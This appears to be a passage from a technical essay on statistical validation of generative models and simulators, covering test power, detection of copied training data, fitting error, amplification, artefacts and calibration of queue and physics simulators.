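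The MMD test can still have low power when the samples are large enough for covariances to matter. Suppose that the real data have 1,000 normal variables in 500 pairs, with a correlation of 0.5 within each pair, and that the model generates all the variables independently. With 100 cases per sample and the usual bandwidth, Yan and Zhang's formula gives a power of about 7%. Yet comparing the correlations of all 499,500 possible pairs, with a strict correction for the number of tests, would almost certainly reveal at least one of the 500 errors. The MMD test therefore usually misses a discrepancy that the samples are large enough to reveal. Searching for errors that involve three variables at a time is much harder, because 1,000 variables form 166 million groups of three.

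### Better tests and what they cost in data

Choosing a better kernel can increase the test's power. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* tunes the kernel on one part of the data and runs the test on the rest. The tuning maximises the estimated squared MMD divided by its standard deviation, a ratio that largely determines power in large samples. If the kernel has a separate weight for each variable, it can give more weight to the variables that differ. A classifier can also focus on those variables, and neither method has to rely on unweighted distances.

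But both have to learn where the difference is from limited data. In the example with 1,000 variables, one is off by half a standard deviation and each sample has 200 cases. A simple linear classifier could weight each variable by its difference in means in half of the cases. Most of these differences are noise, so the classifier's power on the other half is only about 10%, compared with 14% for the MMD test on all the cases. To reach 80% power, the classifier needs about 1,300 cases per sample and the MMD test about 920. Another method is to pick the one variable with the largest difference in the first half and test it on the second. This detects the error slightly more than half the time with only 200 cases per sample. Learning helps here only when the method is based on a correct assumption about the error, in this case that it affects few variables. The New Physics Learning Machine avoids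 splitting the data, but the jet experiments showed that it can also lose much of its advantage when there are many variables.

Analysts can also compare features from a network trained on other data. The features may replace hundreds of thousands of pixels with a few hundred informative numbers, and the analyst needs no extra real data from the system under study. Training the network does take a lot of data, which for Inception was over a million labelled photographs. If the features discard a difference between the real and generated data, comparing more samples will not reveal it.

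Real data also rarely vary independently in every dimension. If 1,000 variables are determined by ten underlying ones, and the points lie on a flat ten-dimensional surface, the distances between the points are the same as in a ten-dimensional space, so a distance test has the power of a ten-dimensional test. The assumptions of both high-dimensional theories exclude such data.

This helps only with errors along the ten main directions. A small error in any other direction barely changes the distances, even if it makes every generated case impossible, as when the momenta no longer add up to zero. The analyst could rescale the data so that every direction had the same variance, but all the dimensions would then affect the test equally, so it would again be a high-dimensional problem. Hotelling's test, a standard multivariate test of means, does this kind of rescaling, which requires estimating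 the covariance between every pair of variables. As Ramdas and colleagues explain, the test loses its power as the number of variables approaches the number of cases, and it cannot be computed in its usual form when there are many more variables than cases.

### Copied training data

No comparison with held-out data can reliably detect a model that copies its training data. Suppose an image generator has stored its 50,000 training photographs and outputs 500 of them, chosen at random without repeats. These come from the same distribution as the held-out photographs, so the null hypothesis is true for the two samples. Every correctly calibrated test therefore rejects the model only at its false-alarm rate, however large the held-out sample is.

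A model that only copies from a set of 50,000 photographs must eventually repeat some of them, so generating more images can reveal the copying. If it copies a different photograph each time, however, its first 50,000 images will contain no repeats, and small random changes to each copy would hide exact repeats after that.

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, point out that copying improves a model's scores on FID, precision and recall, and the MMD when its output is compared with the training set. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest other point, is an exception. If the model reproduces the entire training set, the closest point to each photograph is its own copy, which has the opposite label, so the accuracy is zero. A C2ST that rejects only when accuracy is too high would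 still pass the model.

Meehan and colleagues propose a test that uses the training set as well as generated and held-out data:

1. Measure the distance from each generated point to the nearest training point.
2. Do the same for each held-out point.
3. Compare every generated point with every held-out point, and count the pairs in which the generated point is farther from the training set. Call this count U.
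4. Convert U to a Z-score. With m generated and n held-out points,

Z = (U − mn/2) / √( mn(m + n + 1)/12 )

If the model matches the real distribution, the generated point is farther from the training data in about half of the pairs, and Z is near zero. A very negative Z means the generated points are too close to the training data. Suppose there are 100 points of each kind and the generated point is farther away in only 30% of the 10,000 pairs. Then Z is −4.9, which Meehan and colleagues would take as strong evidence of copying. A large positive Z means the model fits the data badly.

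A model can copy its training data in one region and underfit in another. In a model of handwritten digits, Meehan and colleagues found one region with a Z of −8.5, which indicates copying, and another with a Z of +3.3, which indicates underfitting. A single test on all the data could average these out, so they divide the space into cells by clustering the training data, compute Z in each cell, and take a weighted average.

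The cells don't always solve the problem, because copies and badly placed points can fall in the same cell. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) reports an experiment on artificial data in which the test by Meehan and colleagues missed the lower rates of copying, even when judged by the cell with the strongest sign of copying. A method that checked each training point separately detected every rate tried and gave no false alarm for a perfect model.

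### Separating copying from other errors

Majhi and Bagchi found that Meehan's test can flag a model for copying when it only favors typical images. They show how strong this effect can be using normally distributed data in ten dimensions, with 200 training points and 200 held-out points. One model has no access to the training points but generates values with a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of the true 1, and its Z is −9.8. A model that copies a fifth of its output gets a less extreme Z of −3.7. Their permutation test gives p-values of 0.91 for the first model and 0.0005 for the second.

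Even with shuffling, some statistics flag models that do not copy. One is the share of generated images whose nearest real image is a training image. With a random split of training and held-out images, a test based on this share rejected seven of the 24 generators that reproduced essentially nothing, because their output was slightly closer to the training images than to the held-out ones. Majhi and Bagchi also tried counting only near-copies, defined as generated images closer to a real image than a quarter of the typical spacing between real images. They subtracted the number of near-copies of held-out images from the number of near-copies of training images. A test based on this difference rejected none of the 24 and detected all four generators that copied heavily.

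The narrow definition misses inexact copies. Majhi and Bagchi examined 1,826 images that Stable Diffusion had generated from prompts known to trigger memorised pictures. Only 39 were close copies in their pixels, and most of the others reproduced the layout of a picture without matching it exactly. The researchers detected those using a similarity score from a network trained to recognise copied images.

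Even then, a finding of no copying depended on how they summarised the similarities. For each of 61 memorised pictures, they took the median similarity between the picture and the images generated from its prompts, and compared it with medians for pictures that the model had not memorised. This identified 36 of the 61. They then applied a method that alters the prompts' internal representation to prevent copying, and the same audit identified none. But a simpler rule, which flags a picture if any generated image is similar enough, still flagged 21 pictures at one setting of the method and 9 at a stronger one. The median can't detect occasional copying, so finding none showed only that the model no longer typically copied those pictures.

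### Measuring power with planted faults

Known faults can reveal the blind spots of a map of errors, and they can also measure a test's power:

1. Choose faults that would matter for the model's use, each in several sizes.
2. Draw two samples from one source, of the same sizes as in the real comparison, and put a fault in one of them.
3. Run the entire test as in the real comparison, including any training or choice of bandwidth.
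4. Repeat with new samples and record how often the test rejects. Include some runs with no fault, to check the false-alarm rate.

The samples for estimating the test's power to detect a chosen difference can come from the held-out real data, but splitting those data in two leaves smaller samples than in the real comparison, which usually makes the power look too low. The model can instead generate as many cases as needed. The result then shows how often the test would reject if the real data differed from the model's in the chosen way. It may be misleading if the model is so poor that its data behave quite differently from real data.

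The faults should be of several kinds. An analyst who only shifts means could conclude that the MMD is sensitive and never discover that it misses errors in dependence. Shuffling one variable's values among the cases creates an error in dependence but leaves each variable's distribution unchanged. Deleting all cases of an unusual type tests the power to detect that rare cases are missing.

Majhi and Bagchi started with 500 images from a model that had learned from 5,000 photographs and copied none of them. They replaced some of the images with slightly noisy versions of different training photographs, and ran each test five times at each of two noise levels. With 10 copies (2% of the images), the test that counts near-copies rejected the null hypothesis every time. With 5, it rejected in four of five runs at the lower noise level and three of five at the higher one. The nearest-neighbour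 share and the statistic from Meehan and colleagues needed 50 copies to reject in at least four runs out of five. A non-significant result from either is therefore weak evidence against a copying rate of 2%.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of power. If a test rejects in all five, its true power could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. With 200 runs, an estimate of 80% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

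The analyst should base the sizes of the faults on the model's intended use, not on the observed difference, because power calculated at the observed difference adds no information beyond the p-value. In an ordinary test of means, for example, a p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to a calculated power of about 50%.

A useful report of a non-significant result gives the smallest fault of each kind that the test would probably have detected. For example, if an analyst compares the mean waiting times of 500 real and 500 simulated customers, and waits are independent with a standard deviation of five minutes, the test has 80% power to detect a difference of about 53 seconds. If the simulator omits a type of customer, no test on these data could detect the omission with 80% power unless that type made up at least 0.3% of real customers. The comparison therefore gives some assurance about average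 waits but very little about rare types of customer, such as those who take an hour to serve.

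## What a test that finds a difference shows

A very small p-value practically rules out chance, but it does not show what kind of difference the test found. The model may have the wrong form, as in a queueing simulation where nobody gives up and leaves. It may have the right form but slightly wrong parameters, because its builders estimated them from a limited sample. Or the difference may have nothing to do with the model's purpose, as when a clerk rounded the real waiting times to whole minutes and the simulator did not.

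More training data reduces errors in a model's parameters but cannot correct a model that has the wrong form. Diefenbacher and colleagues give the example of normalizing flows, whose smooth transformations blur sharp edges and tend to place a few points in the empty space between separate clusters. Stopping training too early or using too small a network can also leave errors that more data would not fix.

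### Error from fitting on finite data

Badaracco and colleagues isolated the effect of limited training data by using a model of the correct form. They drew 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 values from a standard normal distribution, fitted a normal curve to them and tested the curve against new values from the original distribution. They repeated this for ten training samples of each size, with 100 test samples for each fit. If the fitted curve were exact, the median p-value would be 0.5. It was close to 0.5 for small test sets, but at all three training sizes it fell towards zero once the test set was larger than the training set.

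The error in the fitted mean is enough to explain this. When the standard deviation is 1, the mean of N_train values typically misses the true mean by about 1/√N_train. A test set of N_test values determines the true mean to within about 1/√N_test. Measured in standard errors of the test, the fitting error is therefore typically

z ≈ (1/√N_train) / (1/√N_test) = √(N_test/N_train)

With 10,000 training values, the fitted mean is typically off by 0.01. The table shows how this error affects a test of the mean that treats the fitted mean as exact.

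| Test values | Standard error of the test | Typical z due to fitting error | Chance of rejection at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.0 | 17% |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 3.2 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 10 | 85% |

Simulators have the same problem when their parameters are estimated from data. If service times have a standard deviation of five minutes and an analyst estimates their mean from 400 customers, the estimate is typically off by about 15 seconds. A comparison with 40,000 other customers has a standard error of only 1.5 seconds, so it will probably reject the simulator even if everything else about it is right.

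Badaracco and colleagues show that if a model has the right form and P parameters, the KL divergence between the true and fitted distributions averages about P/(2N_train), so it grows with the number of parameters. Each parameter contributes equally, however precisely the data determine it. A poorly determined parameter varies more between training sets, but changing it affects the distribution less, and the two effects cancel.

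The best possible test can detect the error in the fit once N_test multiplied by the divergence is around 1. This happens when N_test is roughly N_train/P, the number of training examples divided by the number of parameters. For a model with 383 parameters and 100,000 training examples, that is only a few hundred test cases. Practical tests need more because the tester doesn't know in advance how the fit is wrong.

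The part of the divergence caused by a wrong form does not shrink as the training set grows. An analyst can therefore distinguish a wrong form from fitting error by training the model on increasing amounts of data and finding the test-set size at which each version fails. If fitting error is the only problem, that size should grow in proportion to the training set. If it levels off, the form is probably wrong or the training procedure is failing to find good parameters.

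This check needs several training runs at each size, because the result of a single run depends partly on chance. In eight dimensions, one of the flows that Cappelli and colleagues trained on 200,000 examples had a median Z-score of 9.9, slightly worse than the 8.9 of one trained on 100,000.

### A test that allows for fitting error

If only the mean is uncertain, the remedy is to include the fitting error in the standard error:

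z = (test mean − fitted mean) / √(1/N_train + 1/N_test)

With 10,000 training values and a million test values, the ordinary test rejects when the means differ by more than 0.002, while the corrected test rejects only when they differ by more than 0.02.

Badaracco and colleagues extended this idea to whole distributions in October 2026. Their method, SIGMA, models the data as a mixture of normal distributions and has four steps:

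1. Fit the mixture to the training data, and estimate the standard errors of its parameters and the correlations between them.
2. Adjust the parameters to fit the test data as well as possible, with a penalty proportional to the square of the adjustment in standard errors.
3. Repeat the adjustment, but also let the density rise or fall around 500 points spread across the data space, using Gaussian bumps like those of the New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM).
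4. Use twice the improvement in the penalised log-likelihood from step 2 to step 3 as the test statistic.

If fitting error explains the mismatch, step 2 removes most of it and the bumps add little. The statistic is large only when the test data differ from the model in a way that the model's uncertainty cannot explain.

Badaracco and colleagues tried two ways to calibrate the test. The faster one draws parameter values from a normal distribution around the fitted values and generates test data from each draw. The slower one, a bootstrap, generates new training sets from the fitted mixture and refits the mixture to each from scratch. The bootstrap also accounts for how the fitting algorithm can reach different solutions for different samples.

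In the experiment with the normal curve, the median p-value of the new test stayed close to 0.5 even with a million test values. A harder example had two variables, one with two peaks and the other with a long tail on one side. With 100,000 training points, the ordinary test was reliable only up to about 10,000 test points, and by 100,000 its median p-value was practically zero. The faster version of the new test was reliable up to about 20,000 test points, and the bootstrap version was still reliable at 200,000, the largest size tested.

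Badaracco and colleagues then applied the method to simulated particle jets, which a neural network had reduced to four numbers each. Physicists who search for unusual jets need an accurate model of ordinary ones, because an error in that model can look like a new particle. They again trained each mixture on 100,000 examples. The ordinary test began to fail with fewer than 10,000 test jets. With at least 256 components in the mixture, the bootstrap version was reliable up to 20,000 test jets and noticeably less reliable beyond that. Badaracco and colleagues describe this as an order-of-magnitude improvement, but 20,000 is still well below the size of the training set.

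A mixture with only 128 components did visibly worse, which the paper attributes to having too few components to represent the jets. The test should reject such a model, because the standard errors account only for uncertainty in the fit, not for the model having the wrong form.

A model can pass the corrected test without being accurate. If an analyst estimates a mean from ten values with a known standard deviation of 1, the test on 1,000 new values accepts any difference up to 0.62 because the model's uncertainty is large. A user who needs the mean to within 0.1 still has to compare that uncertainty with that margin.

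### Why the method fails for flows and in high dimensions

Most generative models are neural networks, whose parameters have no simple standard errors. Badaracco and colleagues therefore tried another way of estimating the uncertainty for normalizing flows. They trained 512 flows, each on its own random resampling of the training data, and combined up to 128 of them in a weighted average. The weights could vary within their standard errors during the test, but the flows stayed fixed.

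In the two-variable example, this worked with 128 flows, giving a median p-value of about 0.43 even with 200,000 test points. With 32 flows and 50,000 test points, the median was 0.09, barely higher than the 0.07 from the test that ignored uncertainty.

Allowing the weights to vary made no difference for the four-variable jets. Even the ensemble of 128 flows failed completely by about 20,000 test jets. Changing the weights can correct an error that only some flows make, but it does little about an error they all share. The estimated uncertainty was therefore far smaller than the actual error. Retraining the whole ensemble for every bootstrap sample might have helped, but it would have required too much computation.

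SIGMA avoids this problem because all its parameters can vary, but the number of parameters grows quickly with the number of variables. A mixture of 256 normal distributions has 3,839 parameters for four variables and about 1.3 million for 100. The standard errors are reliable only if the training examples greatly outnumber the parameters. Badaracco and colleagues therefore recommend first reducing the data to a few informative variables, as they did with the jets. The test then cannot detect errors in the information that the reduction discards.

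Checking that the method works also requires held-out data, with at least as many cases as the user eventually wants to analyse. Those data may be unavailable when the model is meant to replace a simulation that takes a lot of computation.

### FlowSim at increasing sample sizes

Cappelli and colleagues applied the NPLM test to FlowSim, a generator that imitates a much slower chain of particle-physics simulations. Each data point was a jet described by 16 properties, such as its momentum, mass and number of particles. They compared samples of FlowSim jets with a million jets from the original simulation, repeating the test 40 times at each sample size. They also tested jets from the simulation against a FlowSim reference. The table gives the median Z-scores.

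| Jets tested | Original simulation as reference | FlowSim as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| 20,000 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| 50,000 | 3.82 | 3.52 |
| 100,000 | 7.08 | 6.47 |
| 200,000 | 11.82 | 11.15 |

The generator was the same in every row, but its score nearly doubled when the sample grew from 50,000 to 100,000 jets. A score based on a mean would grow only as the square root of the sample size. The NPLM score grows faster because a fixed error adds to the statistic in proportion to the sample size, while the statistic's chance variation stays roughly constant.

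Cappelli and colleagues suggest using such results to limit how many events a user generates. Using the original simulation as the reference, they estimate that the median score stays below 1 up to about 10,000 jets, below 3 up to 40,000 and below 5 up to 70,000. But the limit depends on the test. An analysis that concentrates on one badly modelled property could detect the error with fewer events. For this reason, Badaracco and colleagues say the validation test must be at least as powerful as the analysis that will use the model.

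The scores do not show why FlowSim differs from the original simulation. Cappelli and colleagues tested only one trained version, so the error could come from limited training data, the generator's design or both.

### Whether generated data can be more precise than the training data

Physicists who use generative models for fast simulation want to train them on a small sample and then generate a much larger one. This is worthwhile only if the larger sample is more precise than the training data, a gain known as amplification. Diefenbacher and colleagues measure amplification by finding how many real events would have a sampling error equal to the error of an unlimited generated sample. If it would take 500 real events and the model was trained on 100, the amplification factor is 5.

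In *GANplifying Event Samples*, Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2020) found amplification in a simple experiment. They trained a generative adversarial network on 100 values from a distribution with two normal peaks. They then divided the number line into 10, 20 or 50 intervals of equal true probability and measured how far the share of generated values in each interval was from the correct share. By this measure, 10,000 generated values were as accurate as 150 to 500 real ones, with the largest gain for the narrowest intervals. Fitting two normal curves, which requires knowing the form of the distribution, was as accurate as using 300 to almost 1,000 real values.

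Each additional generated event adds less information than the one before. *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) describes a case in which the first 100 generated events carried as much information as 100 training events, but the next 900 together added only as much as another 100 training events. However many events the network generated, they would never have carried as much information as 300 training events.

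Larger gains are possible in more complicated data. In five dimensions, Butter and colleagues found a roughly 25-fold gain when they divided the space into 7,776 cells, although this took more than 100,000 generated events. For a generator trained on 1,000 simulated particle showers, *Calomplification* (2022) reports gains above 50-fold for the detailed correlations between the showers' properties.

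Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar (2020), in *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics*, prove that generated data cannot contain more information about the underlying theory than the training data do. Suppose that physicists want to decide between theories A and B. The theory affects the training data, but once those exist, neither the training of the network nor the generation of new events depends on which theory is true. The probabilities of these later steps are the same under A and B, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio:

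P(training data, network, generated data | A) / P(training data, network, generated data | B) = P(training data | A) / P(training data | B)

Matchev and colleagues compare the generator to software that sharpens a blurred security-camera picture. If the blurred picture could show either of two people, the sharpened version may look like one of them, but it is no better evidence of who was there.

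The two results are compatible because they compare the generated data with different uses of the training data. The theorem assumes that the generator replaces the entire simulation and that analysts can use the training data in any way they like. Butter and colleagues compared generated data with simple counts of the training data, which are not the most precise way to use that data.

Suppose an analyst has 100 values from a normal distribution and wants to estimate the share of the distribution above 2, which is actually 2.3%. Counting the values above 2 gives an estimate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Fitting a normal curve and generating a million values from it reduces the standard error to about 0.9 points, the same as counting about 250 real values. The extra precision comes from knowing that the distribution is normal. The analyst could get the same estimate directly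 from the fitted curve, without generating any values. If the distribution is not normal, the estimate may be wrong.

A neural network relies on a weaker assumption than this, mainly that the distribution is smooth. Diefenbacher and colleagues consider amplification reasonable when that assumption holds and the training data contain every important feature. They think both conditions can be met in well-understood simulations, but not in experimental measurements that may contain unknown features.

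Watts and Crow (2024), in *An information theoretic limit to data amplification*, found that a larger sample can improve statistical significance but does not improve the resolution of the variables. Diefenbacher and colleagues interpret this result as an upper limit for models that make no assumptions about the distribution. Under that limit, n training events can be equivalent to at most about n^1.5 events, or about 32,000 for 1,000 training events. The particle-shower generator exceeded this limit, with a factor of 50 that makes its 1,000 training showers equivalent to 50,000. Its gain must therefore have come partly from assumptions built into the network.

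The size of a generated sample is a poor guide to its precision. If a normal curve with standard deviation 1 is fitted to 10,000 values and used to generate a million more, the mean of the generated values has an apparent standard error of 0.001. But the fitted mean is typically off by 0.01, ten times as much, and every generated value shares that error. Badaracco and colleagues conclude that users can exceed the precision of the training data only if they include the model's uncertainty in their analysis.

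Passing a test does not establish this precision either. *Sample Amplification* (2019) shows that a data set can sometimes be enlarged convincingly even when it is too small to learn the distribution from. Someone who sees only the enlarged set may be unable to tell it from real data, so evaluating a generator properly also requires examining its training data.

### Artefacts

A test can also reject a model because of a detail its users do not care about. In 2016, Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained generative adversarial networks on photographs of bedrooms and faces, and compared the results with 10,000 held-out photographs. Every test they ran directly on the pixels separated real from generated images almost perfectly, whether the generated images looked good or bad, because the networks had left faint checkerboard patterns in all of the generated images.

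The rejections were correct, since real photographs do not contain these patterns, but they could not show which network generated the best images of bedrooms. Lopez-Paz and Oquab therefore repeated the tests on features from a network trained to classify photographs, and the new scores separated better generators from worse ones. The first tests would be more useful for detecting forged photographs.

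Storing and processing data can also create artefacts. If real waiting times are in whole minutes and simulated ones are not, a classifier can tell them apart almost perfectly by checking for decimals. Diefenbacher and colleagues describe a related problem with particle detector data. If researchers divide continuous data into small cells before training, the generator can learn only the divided version, so its output will differ from the original data however well it learns.

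### How to check for artefacts

The simplest precaution is to process both samples with the same units, rounding, file format and exclusion rules. For the waiting times, the analyst would round the simulated values too. Rounding hides some errors of less than a minute, so it is acceptable only if those errors do not matter for the model's use.

The analyst should also run the whole test on two random halves of one real sample, where it should reject at about its stated false-alarm rate. Lopez-Paz and Oquab included such a control when they tested whether a classifier could distinguish photographs of positive facial expressions from negative ones. At the 1% level, the test rejected in 99.7% of trials when the expressions differed, and in 0.2% when both samples contained the same mixture of expressions.

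Two random halves of the real data have been through the same processing, so comparing them cannot reveal a difference in how the analyst handled real and generated data. To check for one, the analyst can put one half through every step applied to the model's output, such as resizing and compression. If the test then rejects far more often than it should, the processing alone can produce a difference.

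Comparing real samples from different days or places also helps interpret the result. Suppose a classifier distinguishes simulated customers from Tuesday's real ones with 58% accuracy, and Wednesday's customers from Tuesday's with 57%. The simulated customers may differ from Tuesday's no more than another ordinary day's customers do. The simulator could still be wrong, because its customers may differ from Tuesday's in a different way than Wednesday's do.

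An analyst who suspects a particular feature can remove it from both samples and retrain the classifier to see how much the result depends on it. The study of simulated telephone customers did this by translating all the messages into polite English, which barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. If accuracy falls from 99% to 55%, the feature accounted for most of what the classifier could detect, but 55% may still be significantly above chance. If accuracy stays at 99%, the remaining differences are enough to identify the generated data, though the suspect feature may also be an artefact.

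## Whether the comparison used to tune a model can also validate it

An analyst who finds a difference between real and simulated data often adjusts the model's parameters until the difference shrinks. Passing the same test afterwards is weaker evidence that the model is right, as with the traffic model tuned to Tuesday's speeds.

### Two ways to tune by comparison

One method of model calibration finds the parameters that minimise a distance between real and simulated data. Key, Gretton and colleagues (2021), in *Composite Goodness-of-fit Tests with Kernels*, do this with the MMD:

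1. Choose starting values for the parameters.
2. Simulate a sample with those values.
3. Compute the squared MMD between this sample and the real data, and work out which small change in the parameters would reduce it fastest.
4. Make that change.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the distance stops falling.

The result is a single best setting. Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives a range of plausible settings instead. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the parameters before seeing the data:

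1. Draw parameter values at random from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set with them.
3. Compute the distance between the simulated and real data, or between summaries of them such as their means.
4. Keep the parameter values if the distance is within a chosen tolerance.
5. Repeat until there are enough kept draws.

If the summary is a mean wait of 5 minutes and the tolerance is half a minute, ABC keeps every draw whose simulated mean wait is between 4.5 and 5.5 minutes. The kept draws approximate the posterior, which is the prior updated using the data.

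*Calibrating Over-Parametrized Simulation Models* (Bai, Balch and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar rule but takes the tolerance from a significance test. The procedure keeps a setting if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance between its output and the real data is below the test's threshold, about 0.136 for 100 real values and a very large simulated sample. It keeps an exactly correct setting about 95% of the time. The threshold shrinks as real data accumulate, so if no setting is correct, the procedure eventually rejects them all.

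### What tuning finds when no setting is right

Suppose a simulator draws service times from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one minute, and the analyst can tune only the mean. In reality, nine in ten customers take 5 minutes on average and the rest take 15, with a standard deviation of one minute within each group. No single mean can reproduce both groups. With plenty of data, ABC sets the simulator's mean to 6 minutes if the summary statistic is the sample mean and to 5.14 if it is the sample median. Minimising the MMD with a bandwidth of one minute gives 5.00, so the slow customers have almost no effect on the result. A mean of 6 minutes is best for planning the cashiers' total workload, and 5 is best for describing a typical customer.

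Ignoring part of the data can help. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) mentions several approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) methods that look for summaries less affected by the model's errors. However, the analyst has to know which features of the data the model should reproduce.

Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, define the target of tuning as the parameter value that minimises a chosen distance, whether or not the model is right. To find a confidence interval for it, they split the real data in two and use one half to pick a candidate value. They then keep every value that does not fit the other half significantly worse than the candidate, so the interval can contain values even if none of them fits well.

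They tested the method by fitting the mean of a normal distribution to data from a distorted one, 50 times. Ordinary 95% intervals based on the likelihood contained the value that minimises the Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two densities, in only 16% of runs, and never contained the value that minimises the MMD. The likelihood intervals were designed for a different target, so these results do not prove them wrong about it, but they do show that the intervals' narrow width was misleading about the other two. The new intervals contained their own targets in at least 98% of runs but were six to eleven times as wide.

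### Why a test on the tuning data is too lenient

The threshold of 0.136 applies when the analyst fixes the model in advance. If the analyst instead estimates a normal curve's mean and variance from the same 100 values, the correct 5% threshold is about 0.089. Fitting moves the curve towards the data, so the largest gap between them is usually smaller than it would be with the true mean and variance.

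An analyst who used the 0.136 threshold anyway would reject truly normal data far less than 1% of the time, according to an approximate formula in the software package statsmodels. The test would also be less likely to detect data that are not normal. For example, a gap of 0.10 has a p-value of 0.27 if the analyst ignores the fitting and about 0.015 after correcting for it.

Key and colleagues explain why this happens with any distance that the analyst minimises. The tuned parameters give the smallest distance of any setting, so they must fit the data at least as well as the true parameters do. For simulators, which have no published table of corrected thresholds, the remedy is the parametric bootstrap:

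1. Tune the model to the real data and record the remaining distance.
2. Use the tuned model to generate an artificial data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Tune the model again, this time to the artificial data, and record the remaining distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Reject the model if the distance in step 1 is larger than 95% of the distances in step 3.

The artificial data come from a model of the right form, so their distances show how closely a correct model fits after tuning. Key and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this test has the correct false-alarm rate in large samples when the distance is the squared MMD. With enough data, it would also reject any model that is wrong at every setting.

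Retuning the model on each of 199 artificial data sets takes about 200 times as long as tuning it once. The wild bootstrap is faster because it does not retune the model. Its false-alarm rate is below the stated level, but it is less likely to detect a wrong model in small samples.

The parametric bootstrap generates its artificial data from the tuned parameters, which may be wrong. Tomaselli and colleagues avoid relying on them by calculating a p-value for each of many parameter values and using the largest. In 50 trials, their test with the Wasserstein distance never rejected a normal model when the data were normal, and always rejected it when the data came from either of two other distributions. The version with the KS distance was less powerful, failing to reject the model in 8 of the 50 trials for one of these distributions, which had heavier tails than the model.

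Testing on held-out data also avoids the leniency, but an ordinary test then counts errors in the fitted parameters as errors in the model. Badaracco and colleagues developed their uncertainty-aware test to address this problem. Retuning hundreds of times is impractical for large image generators, so if a generator was trained directly on the Fréchet distance, that score is poor evidence of its quality.

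Correcting the threshold cannot reveal an error that tuning has almost completely hidden. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) describes physical models that used exponential curves to fit a true relationship that was a straight line. After fitting, the remaining error never exceeded 0.0057, below the measurement noise of 0.01. A standard check on the total size of the remaining error never detected the wrong form. In another case, the error was slightly smaller, at 0.0047, but concentrated in a narrow bump. The standard check missed this too, but the paper's own test, which looks for patterns in the remaining error, detected it in all 100 runs.

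### Two queues with identical times

Even a perfect match may not show that the model has the right mechanism. Consider a queue with one cashier, where customers arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute and service times are exponential with a mean of 1/μ minutes. In the long run, the total time each customer spends waiting and being served follows an exponential distribution with rate μ − λ. Any two settings with the same μ − λ therefore produce the same distribution of total times.

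| | Fast cashier | Slow cashier |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals per minute (λ) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Service rate per minute (μ) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean time in system | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Mean time after 20% more arrivals | 25 minutes | 7.1 minutes |
| Correlation between successive customers' times | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Two settings of a queue model can produce the same distribution of individual times. If the analyst compares only that distribution, no test can distinguish the settings, however large the sample. Holding out data does not help, because another day's times would match both settings equally well. Yet a manager who expects 20% more customers needs to know which setting is right.

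Bai and colleagues found the same problem when they tried 1,000 random settings of a queue whose true values were λ = 0.5 and μ = 1. They compared the average time the first 100 customers spent in the system, and the settings that passed lay near the line μ − λ = 0.5. A method that returns only the best setting could have picked one far from the true values.

Their solution is to keep all the settings that pass and report the highest and lowest predictions among them. Suppose the manager knows only that μ − λ is 0.2 and that λ is between 0.1 and 0.9. The predicted mean after a 20% increase in arrivals ranges from 5.6 to 50 minutes. This range is too wide to be much use, but it correctly shows how little we can learn from the times about a busier queue.

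More informative data would separate the settings. Counting arrivals would measure λ directly. The order of the times also helps, because a long wait is more likely to be followed by another long one when the cashier is busier. *Tracking and Detecting Systematic Errors in Digital Twins* (Rhodes-Leader and Nelson, 2023) mentions a method by Morgan and Barton that distinguishes single-server queues by how they change over time, although its tests involved thousands of customers.

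### Discrepancy terms

Bai and colleagues assume that some setting of the simulator is right. In 2001, Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a method for simulators that are wrong at every setting. In its simplest form, their model is

real output at x = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error

where x describes the conditions, η is the simulator's output and θ its parameters. The discrepancy term δ(x) is an unknown function that represents the simulator's error under each set of conditions. The analyst gives δ a prior, usually one that favours smooth functions, and estimates it together with θ.

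The main objection is that δ is confounded with θ, because a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Suppose a checkout takes 0.1 minutes per item plus one minute for payment, and the simulator leaves out the payment. For x items, it predicts a time of θx. The correct explanation is θ = 0.1 and δ(x) = 1, but θ = 0.15 and δ(x) = 1 − 0.05x give the same total for every x, so only the prior can favour one over the other. If most customers buy 10 to 30 items, a prior that gives more weight to small discrepancies will tend to favour the wrong explanation, because its discrepancy is never more than half a minute in that range.

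Both explanations correctly predict the time at the existing checkout. But if a new scanner halves the time per item, the correct explanation predicts 2 minutes for 20 items and the wrong one predicts 1.5. A discrepancy term can therefore improve predictions under familiar conditions without revealing the true parameters. To learn the parameters, the analyst needs outside information about δ, such as a separate measurement of how long payment takes.

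Tomaselli and colleagues use a similar method for whole distributions. They multiply the model's density by an adjustable factor, such as exp(β₁x³ + β₂x⁴), and tune the βs along with the model's own parameters. In one example with 5,000 values, the estimated mean parameter was close to the true one, but the data came from almost the same expanded model. If they had included a term βx, β would have been completely confounded with the mean θ, and no amount of data could have separated them. Multiplying a normal density with mean θ and variance σ² by exp(βx) only moves its mean to θ + βσ².

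### Wrong simulators in simulation-based inference

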